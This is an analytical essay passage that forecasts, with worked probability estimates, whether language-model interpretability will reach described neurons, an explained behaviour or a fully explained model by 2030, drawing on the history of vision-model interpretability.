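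## Deriving a forecast for language models from the vision record

Most published forecasts about interpretability lack a deadline, a judge or a clear outcome. A forecast based on the vision record can have all three, though it can't be precise. The table lists the vision cases by year. "First claim of opacity" marks when researchers first pointed out that nobody understood something. A rigorous test is a measurement that could have shown the first positive result to be wrong.

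| Case | First claim of opacity | First positive result | First rigorous test | Coverage | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single neurons in AlexNet | 2013 | 2013 | 2017 | Accepted automatic labels for 37% of convolutional neurons | Most of layers 6 and 7, and how the weights produce the responses |
| Heat maps | 2013 | 2013 | 2018 | A map for any decision, but no share of the weights | How the highlighted pixels lead to the answer |
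| Synthetic images | 2013 | 2013 | 2020 | A picture for every neuron in InceptionV1 | What neurons do at ordinary activations |
| Circuits in InceptionV1 | 2013 | 2018 | 2021 | Labels for about 30% of neurons, weights for a few hundred | Most later layers and any path to a label |
| Late layers of InceptionV1 | 2020 | 2026 | None yet | 99 to 100% of the last layer, in a redesigned network | Most of the weights |
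| Adversarial examples | 2013 | 2014 | 2019 | No measured share | The main cause |
| Texture bias | 2018 | 2018 | 2025 | No measured share | How much classifiers rely on texture |
| CLIP and DINOv2 | 2021 | 2021 | 2023, for CLIP | 76% of 50 late neurons and 64 attention heads in CLIP, 32,000 concepts in DINOv2 | Earlier layers and most of the weights |

Some of these dates are judgement calls. For example, the Grad-CAM paper included tests of its method, while most other heat-map methods went untested for years.

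In six of the eight cases, a positive result came within about a year of the complaint. Seven of the cases have had a rigorous test, which came two to seven years after the first positive result, with a median of five years.

The vision cases differ most by grade of understanding. Researchers could label a large share of AlexNet's convolutional neurons within four years. They could not read a neuron's computation from the weights until about 2020, and then only for a few per cent of one network. Nobody fully explained a behaviour or accounted for a whole network. Research on the two cases about behaviour, adversarial examples and texture bias, made little use of neurons. A forecast for language models therefore needs a separate estimate for each grade.

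The coverage column has few entries because few people measured coverage. *From Interpretability Methods to Interpretable Models* (Colin, Oliver and Serre, 2026) concludes that, after more than a decade of work, computer vision has a mature set of tools but has put little effort into measuring how interpretable its models are, or whether they are becoming more so. It argues that whether people can understand a model can "only be measured, not inferred", and that the test should be whether independent evaluators understand it, rather than whether experts can confirm what they already expect. The 30% for InceptionV1 and the 99 to 100% for the redesigned network both come from such experts.

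### Three outcomes for the end of 2030

The forecast covers three outcomes, each with a deadline of 31 December 2030 and a test that outsiders could run.

- *Described neurons.* For most neurons in a leading open language model, a written description lets someone predict when the neuron will fire strongly in new text, and roughly how strongly.
- *An explained behaviour.* For one behaviour that takes several steps, in an ordinary model with at least a billion weights, an explanation based on the model's internal parts predicts its wrong answers as well as its right ones, on prompts that outsiders choose.
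- *A whole model.* Every neuron and weight in such a model has a place in an explanation, or a measurement shows that it makes no difference.

These outcomes correspond to grades 1, 3 and 4. The probabilities below illustrate how to reason from the record. Several inputs are guesses, and readers can substitute their own in the same calculations.

### Described neurons

Researchers are already close to this outcome, since the neuron descriptions in Tigges and colleagues' study predict strong activations fairly well. The team also found that neurons have most of their influence when their activation is in the top or bottom 3% of their range, where the descriptions work best.

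The vision record gives two reasons for caution. People predicted neurons in image models well when the photographs came from the extremes of a neuron's range, but much less well when the photographs were slightly less extreme. Heat maps that looked like convincing explanations also failed when researchers tested them on a network with random weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) shows that several interpretability methods, including sparse autoencoders and some causal analyses, have the same problem and can produce plausible explanations of networks that have learned nothing. The title refers to a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and got apparent signs of social emotion from the standard statistics. A fair test of neuron descriptions would therefore include neurons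 from an untrained model as a control.

Labels for neurons have nevertheless survived testing better than heat maps have. Random rotations destroyed most of AlexNet's detectors, as they should if the labels were real, and Borowski's participants did about as well on random neurons as on hand-picked ones. Suppose that the 2026 result has an 85% chance of surviving outside tests and, if it does, a 95% chance of carrying over to another leading open model by 2030. The probability is then

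0.85 × 0.95 ≈ 81%.

If the descriptions also had to predict weak and moderate activations, 50% would be more reasonable, because nobody has shown that short descriptions can do this. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* cites a 2020 study in which neurons in a small language model responded to 3.6 identifiable patterns on average, so a complete description of a neuron may have to list several patterns.

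### An explained behaviour

Nobody fully explained a behaviour of an image classifier in 13 years, but language models have many more behaviours to choose from, and explaining one is enough. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (Shilov, Fel and colleagues, November 2026) gives the best idea of how much might be explained. The team looked for small groups of neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that work together on many different prompts. They identified the groups from ten million prompts, whereas most earlier studies chose a task first and then searched for its circuit.

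For each prompt, they scored every neuron by multiplying its activation by the gradient of the model's preferred next token:

score = |activation × ∂ log(probability of that token) / ∂ activation|.

The team kept the five highest-scoring neurons in each layer and linked pairs that appeared together more often than their individual frequencies would predict. It then used a standard algorithm for finding clusters in networks to divide the neurons into groups, which it called communities, and discarded any community with more than 128 neurons.

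The team tested the communities on another ten million prompts. They measured how far an intervention moved the model's probabilities using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if nothing changes:

D = Σ p × log(p ÷ q).

Here p is a token's original probability and q its new one. If a model gives one token 90% and another 10%, and an intervention makes both 50%, D is 0.37. To pass, a community had to meet three conditions. Removing it had to move the prediction by at least 0.7. Removing all the other feed-forward neurons in the same layers, apart from a few that are nearly always important, had to move the prediction by at most 0.2. Removing the community and these other neurons together had to move the prediction by at least 0.7. This last condition excludes layers that make no difference to the prediction, where almost any group would look sufficient.

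One community of six neurons in six layers makes the model choose a word that starts with a vowel after "an". After "Diagnostic services play an", the model normally predicts "essential", but without the six neurons it predicts "crucial". On random prompts that end in "an", removing the six gave a median divergence of 4.99. Keeping only these six and four of the nearly always important neurons, out of the 86,016 in those layers, gave a median divergence of just 0.053. Removing any one of the six did almost nothing because the others compensated, so a researcher who switched off neurons one at a time would have missed the group.

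At least one layer's contribution passed the tests on 10.3% of prompts, compared with 3% for a random baseline. The figure fell to 3.3% when a single community had to account for at least 12 layers. These explanations are partial, because the team left the attention components running and intervened only at the last token. Most also concern simple things such as common phrases, formatting and grammar. Among the prompts explained by one set of communities that the team classified, 2.9% involved retrieval or computation. That set covered at most 5.7% of all prompts, so retrieval and computation accounted for less than 0.2% of the total.

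Arithmetic is still a promising candidate for an explained behaviour. Shilov and colleagues describe an earlier study that found 28 neurons in one layer that the same model uses both to add numbers in base 10 and to answer questions about hours, weekdays and months. Another candidate is the question about the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Arora and colleagues found small sets of neurons that represent the intermediate step, from the city to its state, and changed the model's answer by altering them. For either behaviour to count as explained, the account of it would have to predict which sums or capitals the model gets wrong.

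Suppose that five behaviours get a serious attempt by 2030 and that each attempt has a 15% chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.85⁵ ≈ 56%.

The vision record does not rule out a success rate of 15% per attempt, because its two sustained attempts, on texture bias and adversarial examples, would both fail 72% of the time at that rate. But the attempts on language models will share tools and assumptions, so they could all fail for the same reason, which lowers the estimated chance that at least one succeeds to about 50%. With a 5% success rate per attempt, the calculation gives 23%.

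### A whole model

Nobody has accounted for a whole network of any practical size, so there is no completed case from which to take a typical duration. One simple rule needs only the time that a problem has been open. Suppose that a problem stays unsolved for L years in total, and that we happen to look at it at a random moment in that period, after T years. The fraction of the period that has passed, T/L, is then equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The problem will stay unsolved for at least t more years if L is greater than T + t, which means that T/L is less than T/(T + t). The chance of this is

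P(still unsolved after t more years) = T ÷ (T + t).

The early complaints about image classifiers date from 2013, so T is 13, and the end of 2030 is about four years away. The chance that the problem stays unsolved is 13 ÷ 17, or 76%, which leaves 24% for a solution. If research runs three times as fast from now on, the four years do the work of twelve, and the chance of a solution is

12 ÷ (13 + 12) = 48%.

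Neither figure is reliable as an estimate, because the rule has serious weaknesses. Its result depends heavily on the chosen start year. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces interpretability back well before 2013, to work such as Geoffrey Hinton's in 1986, which showed that networks can learn neurons that encode recognizable features. Someone interested only in the current effort on language models could start in 2021.

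| Clock starts | Years unsolved | Solved by end of 2030 at the same pace | At three times the pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1986, with Hinton's networks | 40 | 9% | 23% |
| 2013, with the complaints about AlexNet | 13 | 24% | 48% |
| 2018, when Olah began interpreting weights | 8 | 33% | 60% |
| 2021, when the Circuits work turned to language | 5 | 44% | 71% |

The rule can give perverse results. In the last row, it makes language models look easier to explain than image classifiers only because people have been trying, without success, to explain them for a shorter time.

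The rule also gives every year equal weight, regardless of effort. The number of researchers has grown, so a year in the 2010s should count for less than a year now. If half of all the work since 2013 took place in the last three years, the 13 years are equivalent to only six years at the current rate, and the chance of a solution rises to 4 ÷ (6 + 4), or 40%.

The rule has other weaknesses that are harder to quantify. It assumes that the question is asked at a random moment, but many people are asking now because of the results of late 2026. Their interest may mean that a solution is closer than the rule assumes, or only that the subject is in fashion. The rule also implies that every problem is eventually solved. Someone who thinks there is a one-in-three chance that nobody can ever account for a whole model should reduce the 24% to 16%.

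Most importantly, the rule ignores difficulty. It would give the same 24% chance to explaining a single behaviour of an image classifier, which has also been an open problem since 2013. But a full account of a model would explain its behaviours too, so explaining the whole model can't be more likely than explaining one behaviour. Large language models also have thousands of times as many weights as InceptionV1, which nobody has fully explained. One crude correction is to treat the 24% as the chance of explaining a network of InceptionV1's size, and to suppose that, if this happens, there is a one in four chance of also explaining a language model with a billion weights by the deadline. That gives 6%, or 12% at three times the pace.

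Smaller language models have better prospects. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* suggests that steady progress on good measures of interpretability could lead to an interpretable GPT-1, OpenAI's 2018 language model. That would be a great achievement, but GPT-1 is too small to count for this forecast.

### If the redesigned network counts as a success

Cammarata calls his redesigned version of InceptionV1 the first non-trivial network he feels he mostly understands. If this counts as explaining a whole network, the problem was solved for vision in 13 years, and the rule needs to be extended.

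The rule can also be derived by assuming that a problem has some constant but unknown chance of being solved each year, with every rate equally plausible at the outset. Thirteen years without a solution make high rates unlikely, and averaging over the rates that remain gives T/(T + t) again. If a solution arrived at the end of the 13 years, very low rates become unlikely as well, and the average becomes

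P(a similar problem is still unsolved after t years) = (T ÷ (T + t))².

With T at 13 and t at 4, the chance of no solution is 58%, so the chance of a solution rises from 24% to 42%. At three times the pace, it rises from 48% to 73%. Cammarata also argues that the field misdiagnosed the late layers for about six years. If nobody repeats that mistake with language models, only seven of the 13 years count, and the chance of a solution at the ordinary pace is 60%. None of these figures includes a correction for size.

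The redesigned network does not meet the definition, though, because Cammarata's labels reach only grade 1. Someone who gives a 10% chance that the network will turn out to be fully explained should take a weighted average:

(0.9 × 23.5%) + (0.1 × 41.5%) ≈ 25%.

The dispute over this network therefore matters less to the forecast for a whole model than it first appears. It matters more to the forecast for described neurons, because a careful outside test of Cammarata's labels would show how far to trust such expert judgements.

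### One field and a few people

The eight vision cases are far from independent. They involve the same few networks, most of them trained on ImageNet, and Olah or Cammarata took part in several of them. If the field shared a mistaken assumption, as Cammarata believes it did about superposition, that assumption would have slowed many projects at once. For forecasting, the table may be worth little more than one or two independent cases.

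The record of language research seems similar, however. According to the history by Barez and colleagues, researchers who inspected recurrent networks by hand in 2015 and 2016 found neurons that tracked quotation marks, brackets and the length of a line. Between 2016 and 2019, others trained simple classifiers, called probes, to test whether a layer's activations contained information such as a word's grammatical role. After transformers arrived, researchers made pictures of where a model's attention went. By 2019 they were arguing about whether those pictures explained anything, much as others had argued about heat maps. In both fields, readable pictures spread before anyone had established what they meant, so the pattern is unlikely to be unique to image research.

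### People who left

Work on InceptionV1 slowed after 2021 partly because its main researchers moved to language models. Counting the years since as years of failure makes the problem look harder than it is. If we count only 2018 to 2021, T is 3, and the rule gives a 57% chance of a solution within four years.

But that calculation assumes that people will work steadily on the problem until 2030. Google DeepMind's team, which wrote *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, and Anthropic's team have already turned to more immediate goals. Researchers sometimes leave a problem because progress is slow, so the record should include these departures. There are also signs that more money may go into the work. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reported in November 2026 that OpenAI had discussed an acquisition or partnership with Goodfire,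 and that OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work.

Research on vision models also continued. *How Do Vision Models Work?* (2026), a workshop at a major computer vision conference in June, included papers on a new way of producing heat maps for vision transformers and a method that works backwards from a model's internal representations. These papers fit Colin, Oliver and Serre's complaint that the field keeps building methods. More researchers would have helped explain InceptionV1 only if some of them had studied its weights.

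### Whether language is harder than images

In *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices*, 1a3orn (2023) argues that a model is hard to interpret mainly because of the subject it learns and only slightly because of how it is built. Image models develop detectors for lines, curves, eyes and faces. Text can be about anything that exists, did exist, might exist or could not exist, so "the space of language is larger than the space of images". 1a3orn has high confidence that any system that predicted human writing as well as GPT-4 would be very difficult to interpret at first, whatever its design, because it would have to represent an understanding of the whole world. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) takes a similar view of the role of data.

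If this is right, a forecast based on the vision record is too optimistic. Measurements by inneratom-ai offer some support, since larger language models need more neurons for each token. The communities in Llama-3.1-8B also include thousands of narrow behaviors, such as completing a particular phrase or suppressing the word "fraction". These may not all follow from a short list of principles.

The redesigned vision network is evidence against the strong form of the argument, because Cammarata made the last layer far clearer without changing the photographs. Design evidently matters too, at least for labels. The parts of a larger subject also aren't necessarily harder to understand. An encyclopedia has more articles than a field guide to birds, but each article is no harder to read. Size is therefore a small obstacle to describing neurons, which programs can do in parallel, but a large obstacle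 to explaining a whole model, which requires someone to explain how the parts combine.

1a3orn doesn't conclude that the task is hopeless, and compares people who call networks inscrutable to an astronomer in 1600 who looks at Tycho Brahe's tables of planetary positions and decides that the stars need to be studied some other way. Kepler found his laws of planetary motion in those tables. Nobody knows whether language models have laws of that kind, and writing follows far more rules than planetary motion does.

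### Pictures that are easy to see and features that are easy to name

Vision researchers had an advantage at this stage that language researchers lack, because people can see at a glance that nine photographs all contain spirals. Nine passages of text take minutes to read, and what they have in common may be a word that has not appeared yet, as with the Titanic neuron, which often predicts "boat".

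The next stage, describing features, is easier in language models. A description of a text feature is itself text, so a program can search for matching passages, write new ones and compare its predictions with the neuron's activations. Vision researchers had to invent names such as "high-low frequency detector", and for years they needed human participants to test what their images conveyed. However, a fluent description can stop people from looking further. For example, the automatic description of the neuron that Shone and Dunlap found to add "John" covered when it fires but missed what it does. On balance, text makes neurons easier to describe but does little to help explain the weights.

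### Models that change or stay closed

The most detailed accounts of image models appeared 2.5 to 6.3 years after the models' release. Developers replace leading language models much faster than that, so a complete explanation might describe a model that nobody uses any more. The three outcomes partly avoid this problem, because researchers can choose one open model and keep working on it. The problem remains for anyone who wants to check the model in use today, unless findings about one model also apply to the next.

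In *Can Human Perceptual Similarity Alignment Improve Interpretability in Visual Representations?*, Colin, Oliver and Serre (2026) extracted features from a range of vision transformers and asked people to predict where each feature would be active in a new picture. Models trained without labels and general-purpose "foundation" models were consistently harder to interpret than models trained with labels. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) used the same kind of prediction in a framework for comparing leading vision models. Language models also learn without human labels, so they may resemble the vision models that were harder to interpret, although a prediction task with pictures is only indirect evidence about text.

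Outsiders also can't inspect the weights of the strongest language models. As testingthewaters points out, nobody outside the laboratories knows whether Goodfire's results apply to models with unpublished designs, though at least some of the work probably transfers. Researchers inside a laboratory can study its models, but Colin, Oliver and Serre want outsiders to check the judgement of such experts. A result on a closed model would count for less in this forecast than the same result on an open one, and the forecast doesn't directly cover the most capable systems.

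### AI agents as interpretability researchers

AI agents are the best reason to expect language research to move faster than vision research did. The Circuits team spent months on ten curve detectors. Tigges and colleagues had agents design experiments on neurons and write the descriptions, and Shilov and colleagues used a language model to classify their communities. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) presents an agent that explains known features and searches for new ones by proposing, testing and revising hypotheses. Vision researchers had already built agents that create and edit pictures to find out what a neuron responds to.

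Most of this automation concerns single neurons or features. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) addresses the harder problem of explaining how components connect to perform a task. It notes that existing benchmarks mostly test whether a method can find a circuit, and few test whether it can explain one. Part of its own test uses small transformers derived from known programs, so explanations can be checked against the correct one, which is not available for a model that learned from ordinary text.

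Without known correct explanations to compare against, checking becomes the slow part. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) studied an agent that runs its own experiments on a circuit's components. Its conclusions appeared to agree with those of human experts, but this agreement hid problems with the evaluation. An agent might, for instance, repeat a published explanation it saw in training rather than discover it. Human explanations can also be incomplete, and an agent that improved on them would then score badly.

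A simple calculation shows how much this could limit the gain. Suppose that half of the work of explaining a model consists of producing explanations and half of checking them, and that agents make the first half 50 times as fast but leave the second half unchanged. Research as a whole then speeds up by a factor of

1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 ÷ 50) ≈ 2.

Agents could triple the pace of research only if checking explanations made up less than about a third of the work. At twice the pace, the chance of a solution for a whole model is 8 ÷ 21, or 38%, before the correction for size, compared with 48% at three times the pace. If agents also learn to check explanations reliably, research could speed up by far more than a factor of three, and the years that vision researchers needed would no longer be much of a guide. If agents produce explanations faster than anyone can test them, research on language models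 could repeat the history of heat maps on a larger scale.
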